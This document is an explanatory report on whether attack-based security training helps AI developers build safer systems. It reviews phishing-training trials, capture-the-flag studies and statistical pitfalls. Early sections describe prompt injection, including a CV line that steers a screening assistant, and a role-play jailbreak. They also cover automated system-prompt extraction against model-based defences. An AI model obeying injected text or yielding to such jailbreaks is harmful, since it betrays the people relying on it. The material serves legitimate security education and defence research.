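# Does hands-on adversarial training make AI developers build safer systems?

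## What hands-on adversarial training is and how it could make AI systems safer

Hands-on adversarial training teaches people about security by having them attack systems. For AI, learners spend a few hours trying to make a chatbot leak a secret, or to make an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser) do something its owner never asked for. The hope is that people who have broken an AI system will build their own more carefully.

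Courses in hands-on adversarial training already exist. In October 2026, OpenAI and the security firm SpecterOps launched an eight-hour course, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists another, in which students exploit flaws in AI systems and then, for a final project, protect a live chatbot or an AI application of their own. Only evidence about people can show whether practicing attacks makes them better at protecting systems.

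Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial training" for a method that trains models rather than people. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, give the usual definition: training a model on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool it, so that it copes better with real ones. Results about that method don't carry over to courses for developers, or vice versa. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that training on more attacks had left AI agents easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated. This isn't evidence against teaching developers to attack systems, though a course whose exercises all relied on the same trick would deserve the same suspicion.

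### The attacks and the exercises

Red teaming means testing a system or an organisation by attacking it with its owner's permission. A bank might hire specialists to try to trick its customer-service chatbot into revealing account details before a criminal does. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models, when many failures come from the software, data and people around the model. The same criticism could apply to a training course, since someone who has only attacked a standalone chatbot may have learned little about the product they work on.

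In capture the flag (CTF) games, players prove they have solved a security challenge by recovering a hidden string, called the flag. In an AI challenge, the flag might be a password in the chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions the application's developer puts before the user's input), and the player has to get the chatbot to reveal the password.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the employer's screening assistant to rank that CV first. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks and defences, attributes the problem to applications combining untrusted text with the builder's instructions in the model's input. It calls the attack direct when the user types the text and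 indirect when the text comes from an outside source, such as a web page or the applicant's CV. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that the software-security group OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language-model applications, and that Microsoft's security response centre counts the indirect form among the most common techniques in real incidents.

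A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character with no rules, then ask that character for instructions the model would otherwise refuse to give. The user is the attacker in this case, but is more often the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

### Who can fix what

The term "AI developer" covers two jobs, and learning to attack AI systems is useful in different ways for each. Some developers train models for a model supplier, while many others build applications on a model that a supplier has trained. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) distinguishes between these roles when it classifies defences. A supplier can train a model to behave well when it encounters a prompt injection, then offer that model to everyone who builds on it.

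Application builders usually use a model without modifying it, but they decide which documents it reads, which tools it can use, what a person has to approve, and which checks ordinary code runs before anything leaves the system. Vassilev and colleagues repeat the advice to treat the model as an untrusted component and to design the application so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little with it.

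One experiment suggests how much that choice can matter. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds, and used it to try to extract secrets from system prompts behind nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in separate application code, which an application builder could write without changing the model, checked each response against fixed rules before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, several of the authors work for a company that sells AI testing, and the abstract recommends the company's product. The task also suited a filter, since a program can find a known secret far more easily than it can recognise a payment that nobody should have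 made.

### From the exercise to the product

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. For her training to make the assistant safer, several things have to happen in order. She has to complete the exercise and learn something from it, for instance that a sentence in an email can steer the model. She has to remember this months later, when her team decides whether the assistant may issue refunds without a person's approval. She then has to argue for the approval step and get it built. Finally, that step has to fix a vulnerability that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

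Any of these can fail, and an outsider can now learn less from completion than before. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) found that AI reliably solves easy and intermediate challenges in several standard categories, so a captured flag no longer proves that the player worked anything out.

People can also know about security risks and still fail to act on them. For *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), an instructor gave students a coding assistant without telling them that someone had tampered with it to suggest insecure code. The students were free to reject its suggestions. This tested whether people stay watchful without a warning, as they would need to at work. As the title says, the students were aware but unprepared. In the coding sessions for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that their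 task had not mentioned. One was senior and the other was not, and experience in general did not predict who would notice. Knowledge of the particular kind of problem and a habit of asking the AI tool for secure code seemed to matter instead. Both can be taught, which is mildly encouraging for training, but this is only a hint because just two people caught the problems.

The organisation can also limit what training achieves. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) described red teaming as "the last pass", which typically happens after development has finished, so acting on the findings means costly rework. A developer who applies her training at that stage may be right about a problem and still fail to persuade colleagues to fix it.

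Small losses along the way multiply. The figures that follow are invented, to show the arithmetic. Take 100 developers, each about to build an application with one weakness in it. If 80% complete the course, that leaves 80. If 50% of those remember the lesson when the decision comes up, 40 are left, and if 40% of those act on it, 16. Finally, suppose that the decision can remove 50% of the weaknesses. Then:

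0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08

Eight of the 100 weaknesses are gone, although no single step looked hopeless. Perfect attendance would raise that number to only 10, but it would reach 20 if everyone who remembered also acted.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if each one describes the people who completed the previous step, and shares from separate studies rarely do. People who finish a voluntary course are probably keener than average and may remember more of it, so a retention rate from a compulsory course could be too low for them. The calculation also leaves out the effect on colleagues' work. If one trained person writes a filter that the whole company uses, it could prevent far more than one weakness. But the calculation can also overstate the effect of training, because some developers would have made the safe decision without it.

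Removing 8% of weaknesses can prevent far fewer than 8% of successful attacks. If each application has three weaknesses and training independently removes each one with an 8% chance, all three disappear in about one application in 2,000. An attacker who needs only one weakness can still get into the rest. For this reason, security testers often report both the number of weaknesses and the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a defined test that achieve their goal.

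### The statistics

A control group takes the same test without getting the training, which shows how well the trained people might have done without it. *Security Education in Higher Education through AI-Powered Gamification* (2026) describes a small study that used one. Researchers randomly divided 51 college participants into three groups and, after 30 minutes of learning, gave everyone a 25-question quiz on phishing. The group that used game-like lessons averaged 93.33, and the group that used a commercial training product averaged 85.33. The untrained group averaged 82, so the commercial product's apparent advantage over no training was less than one question.

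A difference between two rates can be given in percentage points or as a relative change. If 30% of untrained developers ship a certain weakness and 20% of trained ones do (invented figures again), training has cut the rate by 10 percentage points, or by a third in relative terms. The same change in points is a larger relative change when the starting rate is low. In *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), a trial that gave ordinary people three minutes of training against AI-related risks, the trained group scored nearly 8 percentage points higher overall than the control group. The paper also reports a 44.4% improvement in ethical judgement, which appears to be a relative figure. A gain of 8 points would be a relative gain of 22% in the control group's weakest area, where it scored 36.0%, and 10% in its strongest, where it scored 81.3%.

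An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the invented example, the odds of shipping the weakness are 30 to 70 (0.43) without training and 20 to 80 (0.25) with it. Dividing 0.25 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no difference. The likelihood fell by only a third, from 30% to 20%, so it is wrong to read 0.58 as "42% less likely", as readers often do. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the likelihoods when the event is rare.

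Tests use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference in scores into a standardised effect size, written d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the trained group averages 5 points more and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would then score higher than about 69% of the untrained group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but training can produce a large d on a quiz without changing what people build.

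A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured an effect. If researchers ran the same study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With 100 developers in each group, the interval for the hypothetical fall of 10 percentage points runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 2, so the result is compatible with a big benefit and with none. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to a fall of between 6 and 14 points.

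### The search for direct evidence

Searches of research preprints, the wider web and news coverage up to December 2026 found no study that links AI red-teaming training to the security of deployed systems. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), an account of that year's DEF CON hacker conference by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had already left open the question of what red teaming can do to make AI systems safer.

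Kakkad and colleagues studied the right kind of exercise, but they only surveyed students' opinions before and after it and did not test what the students could build later. The 15 students tried two AI capture-the-flag challenges, one of which involved corrupting a bakery chatbot's training data. They came away more positive about such games as a way to learn about machine learning, but the researchers had recruited security and capture-the-flag enthusiasts.

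The closest thing to direct evidence is a study of code written with AI help. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had twelve developers write part of a web application with an AI model's help, including features such as login and password reset. The researchers then trained the developers to state security requirements in their prompts and had them write a comparable set of features from scratch. Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 submissions by hand. Confirmed weaknesses fell 31.5%, from 162 to 111, and critical ones fell from 24 to 5. On a score weighted by severity, nine developers improved, two stayed level and one got worse. The gains were largest for weaknesses that developers could address by stating a specific requirement in the prompt, such as who may open which record.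 Weaknesses in session handling did not change.

These effects are large, but the study had no control group. Everyone wrote the trained version second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers had each half of the group do the two sets of tasks in the opposite order, which guards against one set being easier but can't remove the benefit of a second attempt. The training also involved no attacking, and the product was an ordinary web application written with AI, so the study didn't test prompt injection against the finished product.

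The conditions also favoured a large effect. All twelve developers completed the training, and the second run called for the method they had just learned. Forgetting or failing to act could have reduced the effect very little, so the 31.5% mostly measures the last step of the chain, which is the share of weaknesses the taught behaviour removes when people do it. Replacing the invented 50% in the calculation above with 31.5%, while keeping the other invented shares, lowers the total to about 5%.

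Nobody has measured those other shares for AI developers. Employers have measured something similar in office staff for years, by sending them fake phishing emails after a lesson and counting how many people click.

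## What field trials of security awareness training found

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link, open an infected file or give away a password. Employers usually train staff against it in two ways. Annual training is a required yearly course, often a set of online videos and quizzes, that also covers passwords and other risks. In embedded training, the employer sends staff a fake phishing email, or lure, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the test and gives advice on spotting the next one. Embedded training is based on the idea that people learn best right after a mistake.

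Employees in these programmes are the targets of attacks and never carry one out, so the results may not apply to AI developers who learn by attacking. But the trials do measure what people do in their ordinary jobs after training, when they don't know that a particular email is a test. A trial of trained developers would also have to measure what they do in their ordinary work, when they don't know which tasks are tests.

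### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most informative trial was run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees, from doctors and nurses to finance staff. The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. In four groups, employees got a lesson each time they clicked a link in one of the emails. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise with questions, and it either gave general tips or discussed the email the employee had just fallen for. The control group saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

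Each employee received one email a month. The centre used ten lures and varied their order between employees, so that no group would look better just because its later emails were easier to spot. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on an email about vacation policy. If an employer sent everyone the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, clicks would fall by 94% even if employees had learned nothing.

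Embedded training reduced clicking slightly. Averaged over the ten lures, trained employees clicked about 12% of the time and the control group nearly 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The odds ratio for the trained groups against the control group was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes trained users as 9.5% less likely to fail, but 9.5% is the reduction in their odds of failing, not in the probability.

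The benefit also varied from lure to lure. On a fake alert about a login account, 3.4% of the control group clicked, versus about 1.1% of trained employees. On the vacation email, which fooled the most people, 31.0% of the control group and 30.8% of trained employees clicked. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first email. Hundreds of people avoided seven lures and then clicked on the eighth.

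One reason for the small effect is that very few people took a lesson. Only those who clicked were offered one, about 10% of staff in a typical month. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Together, these figures suggest that about 2.4% of staff in the trained groups finished a lesson in a typical month. Employees don't seem to have grown tired of the lessons, because the completion rate was 23% the first time someone saw one and 24% on later occasions. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering lessons, most of which employees didn't finish.

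Ho and colleagues also found no sign that the compulsory annual training helped. Employees had taken the course on different dates, and those who had taken it recently did not click less. For every extra 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000), so people who had taken it longer ago did very slightly better, if anything. Employees who were overdue for the course clicked about as often as those who had finished it within the past month.

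Every full-time employee had to take the course, so this part of the study had no untrained control group. A benefit that never faded would produce the same flat pattern as no benefit. The comparison can't rule out such a lasting benefit, though it seems unlikely given how quickly people's scores on security quizzes fall back. Because the course was mandatory, the control group in the embedded trial had also already had some phishing education, and the 1.7 points are what the embedded lessons added to it.

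### Did completing a lesson help?

Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later lures than those who had opened one without finishing it (odds ratio 0.809, 95% interval 0.730 to 0.896). If the lesson caused this difference, employers could usefully reduce clicks by persuading more people to finish.

Selection could also explain the difference. Employees who finished the lesson might have clicked less even without it, because they decided for themselves whether to finish. People conscientious enough to work through a security exercise in the middle of a busy day may also be the ones who look twice at a suspicious email.

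Ho and colleagues argue that if conscientiousness explained the gap, people who finished the static lessons should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not (odds ratio 1.059, 95% interval 0.978 to 1.146). But the static lessons took less effort to finish. An employee only had to click a button at the bottom of the page, whereas the interactive lessons required an answer to every question. The people who finished the interactive lessons may therefore have been a more careful group.

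The trial assigned employees to interactive or static lessons at random, so a fairer test is to compare everyone in each group, whether or not they finished. Averaged over the ten lures, the published click rates were almost the same, at 12.0% for the interactive groups and 12.1% for the static groups. However, employees completed so few lessons that even a real 19% benefit among finishers would hardly have changed the group's average. The question remains open, as the researchers acknowledge, and an employer who made everyone finish couldn't count on a 19% improvement.

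### When failing is what triggers the training

Embedded training is also hard to evaluate because the people who get the lesson are those who clicked, and they tend to be more likely to click again. In an invented example, a company has 100 careful employees, who click on 5% of lures, and 100 hurried ones, who click on 25%, and its lesson has no effect. On the first lure, 5 careful and 25 hurried employees click, and all 30 see the lesson. On the second, about 22% of those 30 click, because most of them are hurried, compared with about 14% of the other 170.

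The lesson had no effect, but an analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that it made people worse. Another analyst who looked only at the 30 people who saw the lesson might call it a great success, because 78% of them didn't click again.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, encountered both errors in real records. They studied 17 phishing exercises at an American research university between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. Of those who clicked on one lure and saw the lesson, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked. When the researchers instead compared each employee with his or her own average, clicking appeared to make the next click 8.8 percentage points less likely. That result is a statistical artefact, because with only about ten emails per person, each click noticeably raises the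 person's average and makes their results on the other emails look better by comparison.

Hydari and colleagues weighted the records so that people who clicked and people who didn't had similar histories up to that point, and added terms for each person's stable tendency to click. Without either correction, a click appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. With both, the figure was 7.1 points, and a more conservative model gave 1.4. The researchers treat these last two figures as the likely bounds on the effect. If the lower figure is right, nearly 90% of the apparent effect comes from differences between employees rather than from the earlier click.

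Even the lower bound is above zero, so seeing a lesson after clicking may have made people slightly more likely to click again. Hydari and colleagues suspect that people who see a friendly page and face no consequences learn that clicking is safe. But everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the records can't show what the same people would have done without one. To find out, an employer would have to randomly choose, before anyone clicks, who will see a lesson if they click.

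### Other randomised trials

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) describes a 15-month trial in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. If an employee did something dangerous, such as typing in a password, the company showed them a training page, which they didn't have to read. It did this for only half of the employees, and the other half never saw the page.

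The half with training clicked more often, 3,593 times compared with 3,087, or on about 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails. More of them also clicked at least twice (801 people compared with 647). One possible reason is that the training page made people feel protected. In a survey after the trial, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, though, so this explanation is a guess.

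The same trial tested warnings, which the company placed on top of the fake emails for a randomly chosen two thirds of employees. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, and those with a short warning clicked 1,427 times. More detailed warnings did not work significantly better than short ones. Warnings might help less in real use, because in this trial they appeared only on the fake emails, so employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. Still, the short warnings reduced clicks by nearly two thirds, far more than training did in any of these trials.

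*Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with around 11,000 employees of a large American health company. The researchers sent every employee two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart. Some of those who fell for the first got immediate feedback with tips for next time, which cut the share who fell for the second from 50% to 40%. Some of those who ignored the first got a message a week later that congratulated them and asked them to report suspicious emails. Of those who got this message, 20% fell for the second email and 10% reported it, compared with 22% and 7% of those who ignored the first email but got no message.

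Everyone in this comparison had clicked, and only those picked by lottery got feedback, so it avoids the problem of training triggered by failure. Its main weakness is that the follow-up was a single email after two weeks, so the feedback may only have made people more alert for a while.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. About 6,000 employees took a course of video lectures with a quiz, and another 6,000 took the same course followed by interactive exercises in spotting suspicious emails. A control group of 462 received no training until the study was over. Within three months of the course, each of the 12,511 participants received one simulated phishing email.

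Trained employees clicked on phishing links 10.5% of the time, and untrained employees 9.8%. The p-value was 0.450, which means that if training made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time. Reporting rates were also similar, at 9.7% for trained employees and 8.9% for untrained ones. Low completion can't explain the lack of improvement, because all the trained employees had finished the course.

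The small control group can explain some of it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these click rates runs from a reduction of about 2 percentage points with training to an increase of about 3.5. The 1.7-point reduction at UC San Diego Health lies inside that range, so the study could have missed a benefit of the same size at the firm. The paper's title overstates what its data show.

Rozema and Davis also rated how hard each lure was to spot, using a scale from the US standards institute NIST. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy lures to 15.0% for hard ones. The effect of training seemed 9 to 10 points better for hard lures than for easy ones. The test for whether the effect varied with difficulty gave a p-value of 0.014, which Rozema and Davis call non-significant, although researchers usually apply that label only above 0.05. This is limited evidence that training helps most against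 the most convincing attacks. If the lures were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained employees received a hard one, and at UC San Diego Health, training made no difference to the most effective lure.

| Trial | Training | Clicked without it | Clicked with it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Lesson after each click | About 14% | About 12% | 8 months |
| Lain and colleagues (2022) | Voluntary page after a dangerous action | 5.2% | 6.1% | 15 months |
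| Bender and colleagues, people who fell for the first lure | Immediate feedback | 50% | 40% | 2 weeks |
| Bender and colleagues, people who ignored the first lure | Message a week later | 22% | 20% | 2 weeks |
| Rozema and Davis | Compulsory course | 9.8% | 10.5% | Up to 3 months |

The results are similar when averaged over all participants. In the feedback experiment, feedback reduced clicking by 10 points among the roughly 960 people who had fallen for the first lure, but by only 2 points among the roughly 8,700 who had ignored it. Assuming it had no effect on those who had reported the first email, the average reduction was about 2.5 points, close to the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health.

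The short-lived benefit could also come from the reminder rather than the lesson. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the two by sending 4,554 employees three lures over six weeks. Some of those who clicked got training material, while others got only a warning of consequences if they kept failing, with no advice on recognising phishing. Both groups improved compared with employees who got neither, and the warning worked at least as well as the training. Sending the material a day later worked about as well as showing it immediately, which is evidence against the idea that training is especially effective right after a mistake. Rewards for reporting phishing had no visible benefit.

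If training works mainly as a reminder, more study should add little, and the evidence so far fits this. In the same trial, compulsory training did not significantly help the employees who were most prone to clicking. Bender and colleagues describe an earlier study of 5,416 staff at an American healthcare institution, where the worst performers had to take a course. Their click rate fell over time, but no faster than other people's. Punishment seems to have a larger effect. In a Korean field experiment, also described by Bender and colleagues, employees who fell for a lure got a visit from the security team, lost access to the company intranet for a time and had to explain themselves in writing. This cut the share who fell for the next lure by 25 percentage points. Few employers would want to treat their staff this way, and the punished employees still fell for the second lure about twice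 as often as colleagues who had resisted the first.

### Programmes without a control group

Many reports of successful training come from employers that trained everybody and watched the click rate fall. In one of the better-documented examples, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent over 13,000 fake phishing emails to more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. In January, before the compulsory training began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The rate roughly halved within six months and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter.

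This programme tested enforced training, which Lain and colleagues had not done in 2022, and it lasted a full year. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. This could be because the training had protected their colleagues, or because newcomers don't yet know what a normal company email looks like.

The study had no untrained control group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from training rather than from other changes during the year. Some of the 31 lures fooled nobody and one fooled 36% of its recipients, so a different mix from month to month could change the average a lot. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and not reading their email.

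The paper also concludes that employees who received feedback were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The figure comes from the share of people who failed once and never failed again, as in the invented company above, where the lesson was useless. It means little by itself. In the 2022 trial, 4,729 people clicked at least once and 1,448 clicked more than once, so 69% did not repeat the mistake, even though half of the employees never had access to the training page.

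Older studies reported better results than the recent trials, and Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. Several of the successful workplace studies lacked a proper control group. Others took place in laboratories, where volunteers had agreed to spend time on the training, in one case 15 minutes, while most employees at the medical centre closed the training page within seconds. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which is unusual in measuring security incidents rather than clicks. Organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But organisations that take training seriously probably take other precautions too, so the correlation doesn't show that training prevented incidents.

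### Knowledge and behaviour

The meta-analysis *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies and found the same contrast on a larger scale. The overall effect of training was d = 0.75. The effect on things that are supposed to improve behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, was 1.02 (95% interval 0.58 to 1.46). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.02 puts the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people.

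For behaviour, the effect was 0.36, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 64% of untrained people. The interval ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the studies are compatible with anything from slight harm to a large benefit. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the effect is zero, so Prümmer and colleagues go too far when they write of "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". The intervals for knowledge and behaviour overlap, so the size of the gap between the two effects is uncertain.

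The large field trials point to the lower end of the range. An odds ratio can be converted to d by taking its natural logarithm and multiplying by √3/π, or about 0.55. For the embedded training at UC San Diego Health:

ln(0.905) × 0.55 ≈ −0.055

This is a reduction in clicking of about 0.055 standard deviations, roughly a seventh of the pooled effect on behaviour. Even the larger drop in the feedback experiment, from 50% to 40%, is only about 0.22 standard deviations.

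People can know how to recognise a phishing email and still click on one because they aren't thinking about phishing at the time. Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees for their 2024 study, and even those who clicked most often felt they had learned nothing new from the training. They had been short of time or attention. A phishing quiz removes this difficulty, because the person taking it already knows that some of the emails are fake.

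### How long the learning lasts

The best evidence on how soon people forget training comes from a German state office that manages land records. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) studied 409 of its employees, who had to attend a three- to four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. The researchers tested them by asking which emails in a set of screenshots were phishing. Employees did significantly better immediately after the tutorial and four months later than they had before it. After six months, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

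At six months, any remaining gain was too small for the study to distinguish from chance, though people had not necessarily forgotten everything. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, added the missing measurement at five months. They still found a significant improvement, and recommended sending reminders closer to six months than to four. But Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gains from a single training session had disappeared after a month.

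After the tutorial's effect had worn off, Reinheimer and colleagues tried four kinds of reminder: a text, a shorter text, a video and a set of interactive examples. The video and the interactive examples worked best. Six months later, a year after the tutorial, employees who had received either one still did significantly better than they had at the start. The office decided to send both to all staff every six months.

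These studies measured whether people could spot phishing when asked to, and that skill may last much longer than the habit of using it. If a course improved everyday behaviour for four or five months, employees at UC San Diego Health should have clicked less in the months after their annual training, and they didn't. The courses differed, and an in-person tutorial may teach more than online videos. But the German employees might also have shown no improvement if the researchers had counted their clicks on phishing emails in their inboxes.

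In *The effects of group discussion and role-playing training*, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller experiment that combined fake phishing emails with repeated testing of 105 employees of a European university, at three points in time. Some discussed phishing in groups, some acted out phishing scenarios, and a control group did neither. Both trained groups reported more of the fake emails than the control group. Only the role-playing group became significantly more willing than the control group to ask for help with a suspicious message. The result suggests that active, social training can change what people do, but 105 people divided among three groups is too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

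### From one lure to the next

Training is of limited use if it works only against the example in the lesson. Applying a lesson to a different attack is called transfer, and Hydari and colleagues analysed records that give some idea of how it works in phishing. They noted which of five persuasive cues each lure contained: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the organisation's internal affairs. They then measured the similarity of successive lures by dividing the number of cues that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. If one email used authority and urgency and the next used urgency and curiosity, their similarity would be one cue out of three, or 0.33.

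The researchers found that clicking on one lure raised the chance of clicking on the next, and raised it more when the two lures had more cues in common. The increase was 4.1 percentage points when they shared no cues, 7.0 points at the average similarity, and 11.1 points when the cues were identical. If the lesson had taught people to recognise the trick that had just fooled them, they should have done best when the next email used the same trick.

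Hydari and colleagues interpret this as a habit that similar emails trigger again. People may instead have lasting weaknesses for particular kinds of message. Someone who can't resist emails about money would click on two in a row, despite the lesson in between. The statistical model adjusts for each person's general tendency to click, but it may not capture their weakness for particular kinds of message. Under either explanation, an employer that repeats similar lures will see more repeat clicking than one that varies them, even if their training is equally good.

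The lesson seemed to improve reporting more when the next email was unfamiliar. Clicking on one lure and seeing the lesson raised the chance of reporting the next one by about 1.8 percentage points when the two shared no cues, and by almost nothing when they were very similar.

The content of the lesson may also matter. With the plainest pages, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited, and close to zero when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that pointed out the suspicious details in the email, as many lessons do, were associated with slightly more repeat clicking. The university did not assign these designs at random, so other differences between the exercises could be responsible.

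## What capture-the-flag exercises teach

Capture-the-flag players carry out attacks themselves, so these games resemble a course that teaches AI developers to attack AI systems more closely than phishing training does. Students have played them for more than two decades, but few researchers have checked what students learn. Studies more often measure whether players enjoyed the game or felt more confident afterwards, and a player can do both without scoring higher on a test or behaving differently at work.

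### How the games work

Most games use a challenge board, a format that players call "jeopardy" after the American quiz show. Players log in to a website that lists challenges by category, such as cryptography or web security, and shows how many points each challenge is worth. A challenge usually consists of a short description and either a file or the address of a computer to investigate.

*Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a photographer wants help finding the weaknesses in his blog, and the player has to find the flag, which is the text in a file called flag.txt. The exercise is meant to teach SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the application runs them as if its developer had written them. A player might enter a stray quotation mark, notice a database error, and then try different commands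 until the blog reveals the flag. She pastes it into the game's website, which checks it against the stored answer and immediately adds the points to her score.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) describes a typical set of rules. Students in an introductory security course in Singapore individually played two games as homework, one with 8 challenges over 26 days and one with 15 over 24 days. Each challenge was worth between 5 and 25 points. Students could submit any number of wrong flags without penalty, most challenges came with free hints, and a scoreboard showed everyone's total under anonymous names. A few challenges stayed locked until the student had solved an easier one.

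Instructors could learn little from the scores about how students reached their answers. The median score in each game was the maximum available without bonus challenges. A student who needed several hints and three weeks could get the same score as one who finished in an afternoon. The software didn't record when a student opened a challenge, so the instructors couldn't reliably tell how long each challenge took.

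Some students submitted flags they got from classmates. Six students solved challenges without downloading the file they needed to analyse. In seven cases, a student solved a challenge between 9 and 53 seconds after the previous one, although Vykopal and colleagues estimated that even an expert would need 75 seconds. Three students eventually admitted to using other people's flags.

In an attack-and-defence game, every team runs its own copy of the same flawed software on a shared network. Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek describe one such contest, iCTF, in *HackEd*. A team that finds a flaw in its copy repairs it while attacking the same flaw in its rivals' copies. Teams can also learn from rivals' attacks on them by watching the network traffic. They score points for successful attacks and for protecting their own software.

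In other contests, participants only defend. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) describes an American competition in which student teams run a small company's network while volunteers attack it. A program regularly checks whether each service still works, so a team can't do well by switching everything off.

A team can score well on defence without making its software secure. Votipka and colleagues point out that rivals have little time to study a repair, so a team may do just enough to stop the current attack and leave the underlying flaw in place. An AI developer would make the same mistake by responding to a prompt injection by banning the exact phrase the attacker used.

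### The case for learning by attacking

Attacking gives learners quick feedback. If a command opens the database, the player knows it worked, and if it fails, she can change it and try again within seconds. Someone who writes secure code doesn't get this feedback, because a secure program looks the same as a vulnerable one that nobody has attacked yet.

Attacking may also teach people to question a design's assumptions. The developer of a login form probably expects users to type their names, while an attacker wonders what will happen if they type something else. *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security* (Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues, 2005) argued that students who are to understand why security matters need practical experience of how security systems fail.

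Another argument is that attacking motivates people. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* claims that offensive and defensive teaching cover the same core concepts, but that offence is better at producing professionals who keep learning. If so, the advantage must come from how people respond to the teaching, not from its content. Students seem to like learning this way. Of the 16 who answered a survey after the Singapore course, 13 would prefer games to ordinary homework in future, and they mentioned the fun and the chance to learn by trial and error.

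But as Lyu and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to block them all. A developer who finds one hole therefore has to keep looking for others, which a player who already has the flag doesn't need to do.

### What the exercises leave out

Some exercises give players more of this than others. Votipka and colleagues reviewed 31 popular online hacking exercises they had identified in 2019, completing 313 of the challenges. They checked whether each exercise followed principles from research on learning, and 15 of the organisers explained why theirs did or didn't.

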